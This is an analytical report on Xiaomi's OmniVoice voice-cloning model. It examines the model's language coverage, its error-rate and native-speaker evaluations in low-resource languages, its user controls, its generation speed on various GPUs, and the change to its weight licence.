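*Qwen3.8-Omni* (September 2026) compares the naturalness of ready-made voices from five systems, not including OmniVoice. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS won 74.2% of its comparisons, followed by the Qwen model with 72.7%, ByteDance's Seed TTS 2.0 with 66.2%, MiniMax 2.8 with 48.0% and ElevenLabs v3 with 23.1%. The Qwen team has an interest in the result, although a competitor came first. OmniVoice's low error rates don't show how it would have done, since the Qwen team found that pushing error rates down made speech less natural and expressive.

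Google has also released a newer system, Gemini 3.8 TTS, which came out in two versions on 23 September. *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) calls them the company's most expressive audio models yet. They offer more than 2,000 voices and can clone a new one from 30 seconds of audio, according to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026). Fish Audio introduced a new flagship, S3 Pro, on 2 December. *Fish Audio S3 Pro* (Cao, 2026) presents it as a model for live phone calls that reads names, numbers, dates and codes correctly; numbers are a known weakness of OmniVoice.

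These releases make Xiaomi's claim about commercial systems out of date. In the published results, OmniVoice beat two older commercial models on voice similarity and roughly matched them on clarity in most languages. A fair update would require testing OmniVoice, ElevenLabs v3, MiniMax 2.8 and Gemini 3.8 on the same clips and having native speakers rate the results.

### Does any cloning model cover more languages?

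OmniVoice's lead in language coverage has lasted better than its lead in quality. The *X-Voice* paper and the developers' own publications give these counts for other systems:

| System | Languages |
|---|---|
| OmniVoice | 646 |
| Seed TTS 3.0 | over 100 |
| Fish Audio S2 | 80 |
| MiniMax-Speech (2025) | 32 |
| X-Voice | 30 |
| VoxCPM2 | 30 |
| MOSS-TTS | 20 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 16 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 10 |

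The language count for ByteDance's Seed TTS 3.0, released in early December, comes from TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seed TTS 3.0 with more than 1,000 voices* (2026). The model also supports 17 Chinese dialects, but OmniVoice lists about six times as many languages. Meta's MMS covers more than 1,000 languages but can't clone a voice. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues still claimed in the model card that OmniVoice had the broadest language coverage of any zero-shot model, and none of the later systems discussed here is a zero-shot model with broader coverage.

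This coverage has made OmniVoice a common choice for researchers working on smaller languages. *LuxSQA* (2026) describes a project that used it, along with Qwen3-TTS and MMS, to generate Luxembourgish speech for training other systems. In September, *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) compared it with VoxCPM2 and MMS on difficult text such as dates, names and long sentences. The study used the public k2-fsa/OmniVoice weights, which suggests no successor had replaced them by then.

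A system that supports many languages may not speak all of them clearly. Fish Audio S2 supports the third-most languages in the table, but in the X-Voice developers' test its error rate in Lithuanian was 50%, compared with 13% for real recordings and 12% for OmniVoice.

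## How well does it speak low-resource languages?

By automatic measures, OmniVoice speaks most of the 102 languages that Zhu and colleagues tested about as clearly as the people in the test recordings. Native speakers of ten languages gave it mixed ratings in *OpenBibleTTS* (Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues, 2026). They preferred it to real recordings in Hindi, Swahili, Telugu and Vietnamese but rated it far below them in Hausa, Shona and Yoruba. More than 500 of OmniVoice's 646 languages were in neither test.

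### The 102-language test

Zhu and colleagues built their test from FLEURS, a Google collection in which people read translated Wikipedia sentences aloud in 102 languages. Meta's multilingual recogniser, Omnilingual ASR, transcribed both the generated speech and the real recordings. The first, fourth and fifth rows below are their published results, and the others follow from their scores for each language:

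| | Real recordings | OmniVoice |
|---|---|---|
| Average CER | 5.11% | 4.00% |
| Average CER without Urdu | 4.36% | 3.75% |
| Median CER | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Languages at or below 5% | 75 | 82 |
| Languages at or below 10% | 92 | 95 |
| Languages with the lower CER | 25 | 77 |

Some of the low error rates are in languages with very little training audio. OmniVoice has a CER of 1.2% in Filipino with under eight hours of audio, 2.1% in Asturian with eight and a half hours, and 3.1% in Afrikaans with less than four and a half. That is too little to learn a language from scratch, so OmniVoice must be drawing on what it learned from other languages. Asturian is close to Spanish and Afrikaans is close to Dutch, and Spanish and Dutch each have thousands of hours.

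Zhu and colleagues call the average "comparable" to that of real speech. They don't claim better quality than real speech in every language, but they do say OmniVoice has "exceeded the measurement capability of existing ASR models". That is too generous, because a recogniser that can no longer measure the difference between OmniVoice and a person can't show that OmniVoice is as good. In some languages the recogniser can still measure the difference, and OmniVoice is clearly worse.

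### What went wrong with Urdu

Urdu alone accounts for nearly half of the difference between the two averages. The recogniser got 80.27% of the characters wrong in real Urdu recordings and 28.73% in OmniVoice's Urdu speech. Lao, the next worst language for real recordings, had an error rate of 22.87% on them.

Zhu and colleagues don't explain this, but the most likely cause is the script. Urdu and Hindi speakers can understand each other in everyday conversation, but Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. A recogniser that has to identify the language itself can easily write Urdu speech in Devanagari, and then every letter counts as wrong even if it recognised every word. This explanation also fits the size of the error. If words average four letters, one character in five is a space, so a transcript with only the spaces right has a CER of 80%.

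Guzmán and colleagues gave a version of the same recogniser a code for the language and script of each clip. With that code, its word error rate was 19.21% on real Urdu and 19.85% on OmniVoice's Urdu. They used different sentences, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the FLEURS ones, but OmniVoice's huge advantage in Urdu disappears once the recogniser works.

Rahman (2026) checks for this failure in *PashtoTTS-Bench* by measuring what share of each transcript is in the expected script before interpreting the error rate. Zhu and colleagues report no such check, so a smaller version of the same problem could affect other languages.

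### Why real speech can score worse than synthetic speech

Without Urdu, OmniVoice's average error rate is still 0.6 percentage points lower than real speech's. More than half of this lead comes from Irish, Oromo, Pashto, Wolof and Somali. In all five, the recogniser got more than 10% of the characters wrong in the real recordings.

Rahman's study of Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan, helps explain why. Several TTS systems read 200 FLEURS sentences, and two recognisers transcribed the results. One was a small version of Meta's Omnilingual ASR, and the other was a recogniser that Rahman had trained on Pashto:

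| Pashto speech | WER, Meta's recogniser | WER, Pashto recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| OmniVoice, no reference clip | 24.1% | 20.4% |
| Microsoft, GulNawaz voice | 32.8% | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, Latifa voice | 35.6% | 27.0% |
| OmniVoice, cloned voice | 45.4% | 41.2% |
| Real recordings | 47.9% | 34.6% |
| Microsoft, Urdu voice reading Pashto | 90.1% | 77.8% |

Meta's recogniser has an error rate twice as high on real Pashto speakers as on OmniVoice's best mode. Rahman warns against concluding from this that OmniVoice speaks better than they do. Clean synthetic speech is easier to transcribe than real recordings, especially for a recogniser that is weak in Pashto. The Pashto recogniser transcribes real voices better, and the gap in error rates shrinks from 24 points to 14.

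The cloning results are less encouraging. OmniVoice did best when it chose a voice itself. When it cloned one of Microsoft's voices, its error rate nearly doubled, and it produced no audio for five of the 200 sentences. Cloning did much better on a second set of sentences, from Common Voice, where its WER on Meta's recogniser was 34.8%, compared with 39.5% for the Microsoft voice it was imitating. Rahman doesn't explain the difference. Since voice cloning is OmniVoice's main use, anyone planning to use it in Pashto would do well to test it with their own clip and text.

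Rahman also used two language-identification networks to check that OmniVoice was speaking Pashto rather than a neighbouring language. They labelled between 95% and 100% of its FLEURS clips as Pashto, and at most 9% of the clips from the Urdu voice. Rahman discloses having created the training dataset for Microsoft's Pashto voices, so any bias would more likely have favoured Microsoft's voices.

### A test with studio recordings

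Guzmán and colleagues compared OmniVoice with studio recordings of people reading the Bible. They collected roughly 100 hours in each of 37 languages, most of them low-resource. Five TTS systems generated speech from verses in the collection, and the researchers scored the first 500 verses in each language. OmniVoice cloned one voice per language, with no extra training.

The average WER over the 36 languages that the recogniser supports was 18.74% for the real recordings and 21.50% for OmniVoice. OmniVoice's average is raised by Dawro, Ewe, Gamo and Gofa, which are not on its list of supported languages. Without these four, the averages are 16.8% for real speech and 17.9% for OmniVoice, a good result for a system that had to imitate an unfamiliar narrator in every language.

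But in several African languages the ranking is the reverse of the one on FLEURS. The two tests use different error rates, so the comparison to make is between real speech and OmniVoice within each test:

| Language | Real, FLEURS (CER) | OmniVoice, FLEURS (CER) | Real, Bible (WER) | OmniVoice, Bible (WER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 5.14% | 3.03% | 4.06% | 11.72% |
| Luo | 3.58% | 3.37% | 24.37% | 44.80% |
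| Oromo | 12.50% | 4.97% | 24.05% | 30.51% |
| Chichewa | 4.63% | 3.32% | 12.13% | 16.80% |
| Lingala | 2.36% | 1.68% | 3.17% | 5.92% |
| Shona | 4.07% | 1.80% | 16.63% | 11.50% |
| Swahili | 2.41% | 1.37% | 7.28% | 4.03% |

In Hausa, the recogniser transcribed the studio readers almost perfectly but made nearly three times as many errors on OmniVoice's speech, so a weak recogniser can't explain the gap. Whether OmniVoice "matches human speech" in these languages depends partly on the quality of the human recordings.

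The training data may be another reason for the difference. Zhu and colleagues list FLEURS among their training collections, and they made their test from its development and test portions, which researchers normally keep out of training. They don't say which portions OmniVoice trained on. If it trained on all of them, its training data included the test sentences, in some cases read by the same speakers it had to imitate in the test.

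Even if they kept those portions out, the test is easier than it looks. FLEURS has about a dozen hours of audio per language, so it probably supplied much of the training audio for the tested languages that OmniVoice lists with ten hours or less. If so, the test measures how well OmniVoice reads encyclopaedia sentences in these languages after training mostly on recordings of similar sentences. Bible verses, with their unusual names and older phrasing, are a better test of whether it can read other kinds of text.

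A small model trained for one language can still be the better choice. Guzmán and colleagues trained one for each language with EveryVoice, an open toolkit for low-resource TTS. These models have 18 million parameters each, less than a fortieth of OmniVoice's size, and took about 25 hours to train on two GPUs. Their average WER on the Bible was 16.95%, lower than OmniVoice's and even lower than that of the real recordings. But they had the advantage of training on the same narrators and kind of text, and they can't clone a new voice from a clip.

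### What native speakers thought

For ten of the 37 languages, Guzmán and colleagues also recruited three native speakers each. The raters didn't know which system had produced a clip, and gave it one score from 1 to 5 for naturalness and intelligibility together. They heard 60 sentences, a third each from the Bible, FLEURS and a set of everyday conversational sentences. The Gemini model in the comparison is Google's 2.5 Pro TTS preview, which newer versions have since replaced:

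| Language | Real recordings | OmniVoice | EveryVoice | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 4.14 | 4.71 | 4.55 | 4.88 |
| Hindi | 3.10 | 3.62 | 3.43 | 4.83 |
| Telugu | 4.26 | 4.59 | 4.24 | 4.77 |
| Vietnamese | 4.15 | 4.36 | 3.56 | 4.54 |
| Oromo | 3.58 | 3.49 | 4.18 | 2.50 |
| Haitian Creole | 2.70 | 2.18 | 2.90 | 4.82 |
| Turkish | 3.81 | 3.26 | 3.33 | 4.81 |
| Yoruba | 3.94 | 2.83 | 2.93 | 2.36 |
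| Shona | 4.26 | 2.75 | 3.13 | 2.92 |
| Hausa | 4.50 | 2.96 | 3.72 | 4.13 |

These are the most useful results published so far on OmniVoice's quality in smaller languages, because Zhu and colleagues' own listening test covered only Chinese and English. OmniVoice's Swahili is excellent, but its Hausa, Shona and Yoruba score more than a point below real speech on a five-point scale. Gemini's scores vary even more, from 4.88 in Swahili to 2.36 in Yoruba.

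The individual scores are rough, though, because three raters can disagree a lot and OmniVoice copied only one clip per language. A poorly chosen clip would lower all its ratings in that language. This may have happened in Turkish, where OmniVoice's error rate is low on other tests. The conversational sentences had no real recordings, so the averages for real speech cover only two of the three sets.

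OmniVoice did better relative to EveryVoice on non-Biblical text than on Biblical text. On non-Biblical text, it overtook the single-language models in the better-resourced languages of the ten, but not in Hausa, Oromo, Shona or Yoruba.

### What a recogniser can miss

The Hausa and Shona results show a basic weakness in the FLEURS test. In both languages, OmniVoice made fewer errors on the test than real speakers, but native listeners rated it about one and a half points below real speech. Both languages use tone to distinguish words but don't mark it in everyday spelling. If every tone in a sentence were wrong, a listener would notice at once, but a speech recogniser could still produce a perfect transcript as long as the consonants, vowels and context were enough to identify the words.

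The other ratings fit this explanation reasonably well. OmniVoice got its highest rating in Swahili, which has no tones. Vietnamese has six tones in its northern standard, but its spelling marks them all, and OmniVoice trained on over 1,000 hours of Vietnamese. Guzmán and colleagues likewise suggest that tone and inconsistent spelling make African languages harder for current TTS systems. They didn't test this, and ten languages are too few to settle it. Having raters mark individual tone errors could show how much of the problem comes from tone and how much from something else, such as rhythm.

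A recogniser can also miss misplaced stress, flat intonation and a foreign accent. Rahman adds that only native listeners can confirm whether a system merges sounds that the language keeps apart or misreads an ambiguous letter. In the Pashto test, OmniVoice's error rate was no higher on sentences containing Pashto's rarer sounds, but almost all the sentences may contain some of them, and a recogniser could output the intended word even if a sound was wrong.

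Error rates are still useful for telling poor systems from good ones. When Guzmán and colleagues ranked the systems within each language, the rankings by WER closely matched the listeners' rankings in seven of the ten languages. Rankings by a newer version of UTMOS did so in only three. It gave Gemini the highest score in every language, including Yoruba, where listeners rated Gemini near the bottom.

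### Where OmniVoice does worse than real speech

In 25 of the 102 FLEURS languages, OmniVoice has a higher error rate than the real recordings. Most of the differences are small, but these seven exceed two percentage points:

| Language | Real recordings (CER) | OmniVoice (CER) |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | 11.01% | 21.92% |
| Burmese | 6.77% | 12.20% |
| Khmer | 6.20% | 11.48% |
| Hebrew | 4.91% | 9.75% |
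| Yoruba | 17.97% | 21.37% |
| Lao | 22.87% | 25.51% |
| Amharic | 4.98% | 7.30% |

A shortage of recordings only partly explains the errors. Burmese and Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, both have about 12 hours of training audio, but Cebuano's CER is only 1.8%. Khmer and Filipino each have between seven and eight hours, but Khmer's error rate is nine times higher. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss the causes, so the explanations below are inferences from how these languages work.

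Cebuano and Filipino use the Latin alphabet and are spelled largely as they sound. Many Burmese and Khmer spellings reflect older pronunciations, and both languages, like Lao, are normally written without spaces between words. OmniVoice has to learn both the word boundaries and the sounds from a few hours of examples. Tone may add to the difficulty in Burmese and Lao, but it can't be the whole explanation because standard Khmer has no tones.

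Written Hebrew normally leaves out most vowels, so a reader has to recognise each word to know how to say it. That is hard to learn from 13 hours of speech. Standard Arabic also omits its short vowels, but OmniVoice's CER in Arabic is only 1.92%. OmniVoice was trained on far more Arabic speech, and Qwen3 was probably trained on far more Arabic text than Hebrew. OmniVoice may mispronounce Hebrew more often than its CER suggests, because a wrong vowel counts as an error only if it makes the recogniser transcribe different letters.

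Yoruba's full spelling marks tone with accents and certain vowels with dots, but many writers leave some or all of these out. Inconsistent transcripts make the tones harder to learn and to score. The recogniser also does poorly on real speech in FLEURS, with a character error rate of 17.97%. On the Bible readings, the word error rate was 6.61% for real Yoruba speech and 10.33% for OmniVoice. Word error rates are usually higher than character error rates, so differences in the recordings or in how the teams treated accents probably explain much of the FLEURS figure. OmniVoice does worse than real speech in both tests, and listeners also judged it worse.

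The Cantonese result is the hardest to explain, because OmniVoice had more than 13,000 hours of Cantonese training audio. Whisper's mistakes caused most of the high Cantonese error rate in the earlier 24-language comparison. But the FLEURS test used Meta's recogniser, which made only half as many errors on real Cantonese speakers as on OmniVoice. Zhu and colleagues could check whether this recogniser has a particular problem with OmniVoice's speech by scoring the same clips with SenseVoice-Small, as they did in the earlier comparison.

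### Bengali customer service and Arabic dialects

Paul and Fuji (2026), in *Building and Evaluating a Synthetic Bengali Speech Resource for Telecom Customer Care*, generated 10,000 Bengali sentences about matters such as failed top-ups and blocked SIM cards. They used OmniVoice's faster 16-step setting and cloned one woman's voice with her permission. The almost 27 hours of speech had a WER of 2.54% and a CER of 0.59%, and at least half of the clips had no errors.

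That is good evidence that OmniVoice can produce usable Bengali in bulk, but Paul and Fuji caution against treating it as an independent benchmark. They had fine-tuned their recogniser on Bengali telecom speech, so it was tuned to exactly these phrases and could often recognise a badly pronounced word. They also standardised spelling variants before scoring and checked only a selection of clips by ear. The Bible test, which had none of these advantages, supports a similar conclusion: OmniVoice's Bengali had a WER of 11.88%, compared with 12.25% for real Bengali speech. But Bengali has 272 hours of training audio, far more than most languages on the list.

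It is unclear how well OmniVoice speaks Arabic dialects. It trained on nearly 100 hours of Gulf Arabic but only about 20 minutes of Dhofari Arabic, spoken in Oman. Zhu and colleagues published scores only for Modern Standard Arabic, which people use for news and formal writing but rarely at home. A small user benchmark by aufklarer, *Benchmark result*, found no recognition errors in OmniVoice's Arabic, but it also tested Modern Standard Arabic. Guzmán and colleagues label one of their Bible collections Egyptian Arabic but give it the code for Standard Arabic, so OmniVoice's low error rate there, 4.61%, may not reflect how well it speaks Egyptian Arabic.

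Habibi, an open voice-cloning model from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the video company Kuaishou and others, specialises in Arabic and covers more than 20 regional varieties, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Its developers say it beat a leading commercial model, which Xinhua doesn't name, on major dialect tests. Zhu and colleagues used Habibi's paper to find four of their own Arabic collections, but they didn't compare OmniVoice with Habibi. That comparison would be fairly easy to run because Habibi's test data is public. Until someone runs it, a developer who needs Moroccan or Iraqi speech has more reason to start with Habibi, since it was built for dialects.

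Further training can also improve OmniVoice itself. Entrants in a 2026 research competition on cross-lingual voice cloning reduced its errors in Arabic, Chinese and French by fine-tuning it on synthetic speech. Those languages already have plenty of data, so the result doesn't show how much a language with ten hours of data would gain.

### The languages without scores

Zhu and colleagues published no quality scores for 544 of OmniVoice's 646 languages. The developers of phoonnx ran their own FLEURS tests on a sample of languages, comparing a speech recogniser's results on OmniVoice's output with its results on real recordings. They describe the remaining languages as "untested, not verified".

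Results for the 102 tested languages are a poor guide to how well OmniVoice speaks the others. The tested languages include nearly all the world's largest, and even the smaller ones have clear read speech in FLEURS. Most of the others have about ten hours of recordings, often of unscripted speech with inconsistently spelled transcripts. OmniVoice has therefore trained on less read speech in these languages, and many have no large related language on the list for it to learn from.

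Haitian Creole is on OmniVoice's language list, but the model trained on less than two and a half minutes of it. Its WER on Bible sentences was 38%, and listeners rated it 2.18 out of 5, its lowest rating in any of the ten languages. The recordings and their transcripts may not match well, since real speech also scored badly, but Gemini read the same sentences with a WER of 15% and a rating of 4.82. OmniVoice also reached 15% in Chhattisgarhi, an Indian language that isn't on its list but is closely related to Hindi. Training on a large related language can evidently help more than training on a few minutes of the language itself.

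Meta's recogniser could be used to test many more languages automatically, because it supports most of those in Meta's own corpus. But it learned them partly from the same recordings as OmniVoice, so if a recording had the wrong language label, both models would have learned the same mistake and the error rate would stay low. Only native speakers can catch such mistakes. Guzmán and colleagues paid three raters per language $80 each. At that rate, covering the 544 languages would cost about $130,000, if suitable people could be found.

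For a few languages, better training data is already available. The Bible collection contains 104 hours of Haitian Creole, about 2,600 times as much as OmniVoice was trained on, and the licence allows reuse. Guzmán and colleagues tested OmniVoice only as released, so it is unknown how much the model would improve if trained on those recordings.

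## What can users control, and how fast does it run?

Users can give OmniVoice a clip to imitate, choose a voice's features from a fixed list, or let the model choose the voice. They can also insert laughs and sighs and correct how it pronounces a word, though some of these controls work only in Chinese and English. On a data-centre GPU, generating ten seconds of speech takes about 0.6 seconds at the default settings. Reaching the advertised speed of "40 times real time" requires using half the usual number of steps and generating several pieces of speech at once.

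### Cloning a voice

Zhu and colleagues trained OmniVoice mainly for cloning, by having it continue real recordings, and they call cloning the most stable of the three modes. A user might record six seconds of their own voice, type out what they said, and add the line they want to hear. The software can save the encoded clip as a file, so the user doesn't have to process the recording again.

The recommended clip length is 3 to 10 seconds. According to Zhu and colleagues, a longer clip slows generation and may make the clone worse. Generation slows because the clip is part of the sequence the model processes at every step. A one-minute clip adds 1,500 positions to that sequence, six times as many as ten seconds of new speech.

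The transcript also has to match what is left of the clip after OmniVoice cuts long silences. MLX-Audio, a version of the software for Apple computers, comes with a warning that extra words in the transcript will leak into the new speech. This happens because no marker separates the transcript from the new text.

### Designing a voice or leaving it open

Voice design needs no recording. The user writes a short instruction such as "female, low pitch, british accent", choosing at most one option from each category in k2-fsa's *Voice Design*:

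| Category | Options |
|---|---|
| Gender | Male, female |
| Age | Child, teenager, young adult, middle-aged, elderly |
| Pitch | Five levels from very low to very high |
| Style | Whisper |
| English accent | American, British, Australian, Canadian, Indian, Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian |
| Chinese dialect | Twelve, including those of Sichuan, Henan and the north-east |

Zhu and colleagues trained this mode by putting the speaker's attributes into the instruction at the start of the input. They don't explain how they labelled the recordings. Many of the examples probably came from the training data's collections of whispering, accented English, and speech by children and very old people.

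Users can describe a voice only with the attributes on the list, which has no word for hoarse, warm or nervous, although Gizmochina reported that they can create voices "simply by describing" them. Accents work only with English text, and dialects only with Chinese text. k2-fsa warns that some attributes in a combination may have no effect because of gaps in the training data. For example, the collection of young children's speech is in Mandarin, so a child's voice with an Indian accent may be hard to produce.

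The biggest limit is that Zhu and colleagues trained voice design only on Chinese and English data. They say it can work in other languages but may be unstable in some low-resource ones. Someone who wants a Shona voice but has no Shona speaker to record would therefore have to use voice design that was not trained on Shona.

In the third mode, automatic voice, the user supplies only text. Zhu and colleagues describe no separate training for it. It works like voice design with every attribute left blank, so the network fills them all in. The voice is random, so two sentences generated separately may sound like two people. A user who likes the first result can keep the same voice by using that result as the reference clip for everything that follows.

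The two modes that don't use a reference clip are unreliable for very short speech. *Tips & Notes*, a page of the project's documentation, recommends a clip for anything of one or two seconds. According to the same page, the model will most likely follow the clip if the user also supplies an instruction that conflicts with it. If the two agree, the instruction can make the clone more stable, for example when a Sichuanese clip comes with an instruction for Sichuan dialect.

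### A foreign voice keeps its accent

In their instructions for OmniVoice, Zhu and colleagues write that when the clip and the new text are in different languages, the speech will carry an accent from the clip's language. For standard pronunciation, they recommend a clip in the language of the new text. Xiaomi Tech's promotion is less cautious. It uses the slogan "if you can speak one language, you can speak thousands" and describes "natural-sounding" Japanese and Korean generated from a Chinese clip.

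The training method probably explains this. The clip and the speech the network had to predict came from the same recording, so an accent in the first few seconds was also present in the rest. Continuing the accent lowered the loss, and the network got little or no training in separating a person's voice from how that person pronounces a particular language.

An instruction is unlikely to remove the accent, because the model usually follows the clip when the two conflict. A person who speaks only Chinese can't supply a Japanese clip either, and the slogan is aimed at such people. The accent may not matter in a dubbed interview, where the audience knows the speaker is foreign, but it would be a serious fault in a recording for language learners. Zhu and colleagues don't measure how strong the accent is.

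### Cleaner speech from a noisy clip

To keep OmniVoice from copying the noise in a clip, Zhu and colleagues added artificial noise and echo to the clip in some training examples, but left the rest of the recording, which the network had to predict, unchanged. They marked these examples with a "denoise" token. To predict the rest well, the network had to carry over the speaker's voice without the added noise. The software includes the token by default, but users can switch it off.

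OmniVoice feeds the noisy tokens from the reference recording into the network, which has learned to leave the noise out of the new speech. It doesn't produce a cleaned clip, although Gizmochina described this as removing background noise from the recording.

Zhu and colleagues trained the two-language model with and without the denoising task. On LibriSpeech-PC, denoising raised UTMOS from 4.23 to 4.32 and lowered similarity (SIM-o) from 0.697 to 0.668, while the error rate hardly changed (1.56% with denoising, 1.57% without). Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower similarity to output that is more "standardized" than the noisy clip, so some of the drop is intended. But SIM-o would also fall if denoising made the voice itself more generic, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

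The test also uses the part of LibriSpeech labelled "clean", so it mostly measures how much denoising worsens the results when the clip is already good. The benefit for a noisy clip, such as a recording made in a busy street, remains unmeasured. Zhu and colleagues mention only noise and echo, so a clip with a second person talking in the background may still cause trouble. With a good studio clip, it is worth trying the model with denoising off.

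### Laughs, sighs and difficult words

Users can add nonverbal sounds to the speech by placing tags in square brackets in the text. In the project's example, "[laughter] You really got me", the speaker laughs before the sentence begins. "[sigh]" works the same way. The other 11 tags produce short interjections expressing a question, surprise, confirmation or dissatisfaction, such as "[surprise-wa]". Zhu and colleagues trained the model to produce these sounds using speech collections rich in them, including NVSpeech and NonVerbalSpeech-38K.

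Users can also correct pronunciation. In Chinese, they replace a character with its pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and a tone number. The character 折 is read *zhé* in the word for giving a discount, *shé* in the word for losing money on a sale, and *zhē* in a word for putting someone through trouble. Writing 打ZHE2 instead of 打折 selects the first reading.

For English, the user writes the sounds in the notation of Carnegie Mellon University's (CMU) pronunciation dictionary. "He plays the [B EY1 S] guitar" gives the pronunciation of the musical "bass", and "[B AE1 S]" gives that of the fish. The 1 marks the stressed vowel.

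To teach the model this notation, Zhu and colleagues replaced randomly chosen characters and words in the training transcripts with their pinyin or CMU spelling. They call the result "deterministic control", which is probably too strong, because the network learned the notation from examples and can in principle still get it wrong. They publish no test of how reliably the corrections, tags or voice attributes work. Denoising is the only one of these controls with a published score.

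The other 644 languages have no such notation, so a user can only respell a word and listen to the result. These languages include Hebrew and Yoruba, where ordinary spelling often leaves out the vowels or tones that a reader needs. According to *Tips & Notes*, the model accepts Hokkien, a Chinese language of Fujian and Taiwan, only in Tâi-lô, a system that uses Latin letters, and not in Chinese characters.

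The add-on that turns numbers into words is off by default, so users have to switch it on or write the words themselves.

Users can also set the length of the speech to fit a gap, such as a line in a dubbed film. OmniVoice's *Generation Parameters* lists two ways to do this. A speed of 1.2 makes the speech a sixth shorter than the estimate, and a fixed duration overrides both the estimate and the speed. The same page lists a setting that, at zero, removes the randomness from the order in which OmniVoice fills the grid. If the other settings stay at their defaults, the same input should then give the same speech every time.

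### What "40 times real time" means

Zhu and colleagues measured OmniVoice's speed on an H20, an Nvidia data-centre GPU for the Chinese market. They used a three-second clip to generate ten seconds of speech, and varied the number of steps and the batch size, which is how many pieces of speech the GPU generates together. The table gives the real-time factor, with the multiple of playback speed in brackets:

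| Batch size | 16 steps | 32 steps (default) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0319 (31×) | 0.0598 (17×) |
| 2 | 0.0263 (38×) | 0.0486 (21×) |
| 4 | 0.0235 (43×) | 0.0436 (23×) |
| 8 | 0.0224 (45×) | 0.0414 (24×) |

The model card lists a speed of "40x faster than real-time", a real-time factor of 0.025, without giving the settings. In Zhu and colleagues' measurements, that speed falls between the results for batches of two and four at 16 steps. At the default 32 steps, which most of their quality scores use, the H20 GPU never exceeds 24 times real time. Quality drops only a little at 16 steps in English and Chinese, so the claim is fair for someone producing audio in bulk in those languages.

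Batched speed is misleading for someone waiting for a single reply. A batch of four at 16 steps produces 40 seconds of speech in 0.94 seconds, but each of the four listeners waits the full 0.94 seconds, compared with 0.32 seconds for a request run alone. OmniVoice also can't start playing a passage until the whole passage is finished, because the last steps fill much of the grid across its whole length.

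Even so, OmniVoice is fast for its size. ZipVoice, which has about an eighth as many parameters, had a real-time factor of 0.0557 with 16 steps on the same test, compared with 0.0319 for OmniVoice.

Later versions of the software are much faster. Zhu and colleagues added support for FlashInfer, a library of optimised code for Nvidia GPUs, and tested it on an H100, a more powerful chip. This test used the default 32 steps and the 2,020 Chinese samples of Seed-TTS:

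| Batch size | Standard software | With FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0899 (11×) | 0.0430 (23×) |
| 2 | 0.0480 (21×) | 0.0245 (41×) |
| 4 | 0.0331 (30×) | 0.0152 (66×) |
| 8 | 0.0298 (34×) | 0.0115 (87×) |

With FlashInfer, OmniVoice generates speech at more than 40 times real-time speed without cutting any steps, provided the batch size is at least two. At a batch size of eight, it generates an hour of audio in about 41 seconds. Zhu and colleagues call the speed-up lossless because a test with a speech recogniser showed no loss in the output, but that test could miss a small change in the voice.

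When generating one sample at a time with the standard software, the H100 looks slower per second of audio than the weaker H20, probably mainly because its test samples are shorter. They average about six seconds and take roughly 0.53 seconds each to generate, compared with 0.60 seconds for a ten-second sample on the H20. Each step involves so little work that the GPU sits idle between instructions much of the time, so a faster chip hardly helps.

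FlashInfer reduces this waiting by merging several small operations into one. It also packs the two runs that guidance requires at each step into a single sequence. The optional CUDA graphs setting records the full series of instructions so that the GPU can replay it without waiting for each one. This lowers the real-time factor for single requests from 0.0430 to 0.0367.

### Running it at home

OmniVoice runs on Nvidia graphics cards, Macs with Apple chips, and Intel Arc cards, and doesn't need a data-centre GPU. The smallest card that Zhu and colleagues list as tested is the Arc A310, an entry-level model with 4 GB of memory. That is plausible, because 800 million parameters at two bytes each take up only 1.6 GB. Long texts need hardly any more memory than short ones because the software generates the speech in pieces.

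Whisper uses extra memory if it has to transcribe the clip. If the graphics card has little memory, users can type the transcript themselves or run Whisper on the CPU.

Other developers also offer versions of the model. MLX-Audio uses Apple's MLX framework, and phoonnx uses ONNX, a format that works with many kinds of hardware. The phoonnx version stores the network at full precision, which takes about twice as much memory, because its developers haven't yet produced a compressed version that passes their accuracy tests.

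Zhu and colleagues don't publish speeds for any of this consumer hardware. Gizmochina suggested that running at 40 times real time could make OmniVoice easier to use in consumer products, but that figure comes from a data-centre GPU. FlashInfer works only on Nvidia GPUs, so owners of Macs and Intel cards can't use it to speed up OmniVoice.

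## How open is the release?

Anyone can download OmniVoice and run it for free, but its parts have different licences. Companies may use and sell the code but may not use the weights commercially. The audio tokenizer and the training recordings belong to other groups, which set their own terms.

| Part | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
| Weights | CC-BY-NC (Apache 2.0 at first) | Not allowed |
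| Audio tokenizer | Boson AI's own licence | Reportedly allowed up to 100,000 users a year |
| Training data | A separate licence for each collection | Depends on the collection |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the code, as long as they keep the copyright notices. Xiaomi can't license the training data in the same way because it doesn't own the recordings. Anyone who wants to repeat the training has to get each collection from its publisher and accept the publisher's terms.

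### How the licence changed

Zhu and colleagues first offered the weights under Apache 2.0 too, and about three weeks after the release, 정상록 told developers that commercial use was allowed. Later, in a Hugging Face discussion titled *How this can be Apache-2.0 if it used Emilia as dataset*, vquilonr asked how that licence fitted with the one on Emilia, which was part of the training data. The team replied that it had changed the licence to CC-BY-NC, which rules out commercial use. In the model card, Zhu and colleagues now attribute the restriction to "constraints from its training data (e.g., Emilia)".

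The license change most likely came between 19 June and 7 July 2026, about three months after the release. The discussion has no visible date, but a copy of OmniVoice's Hugging Face page saved on 19 June still had the Apache label, and a copy of the discussion saved on 7 July already had the team's reply. The model card still listed CC-BY-NC in late November, according to a mirror on the Chinese site GitCode.

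Xiaomi's code is under Apache 2.0. The weights were too in May, when most of the coverage appeared, but they no longer are. The data was never released under that license, although some reports say that all three were.

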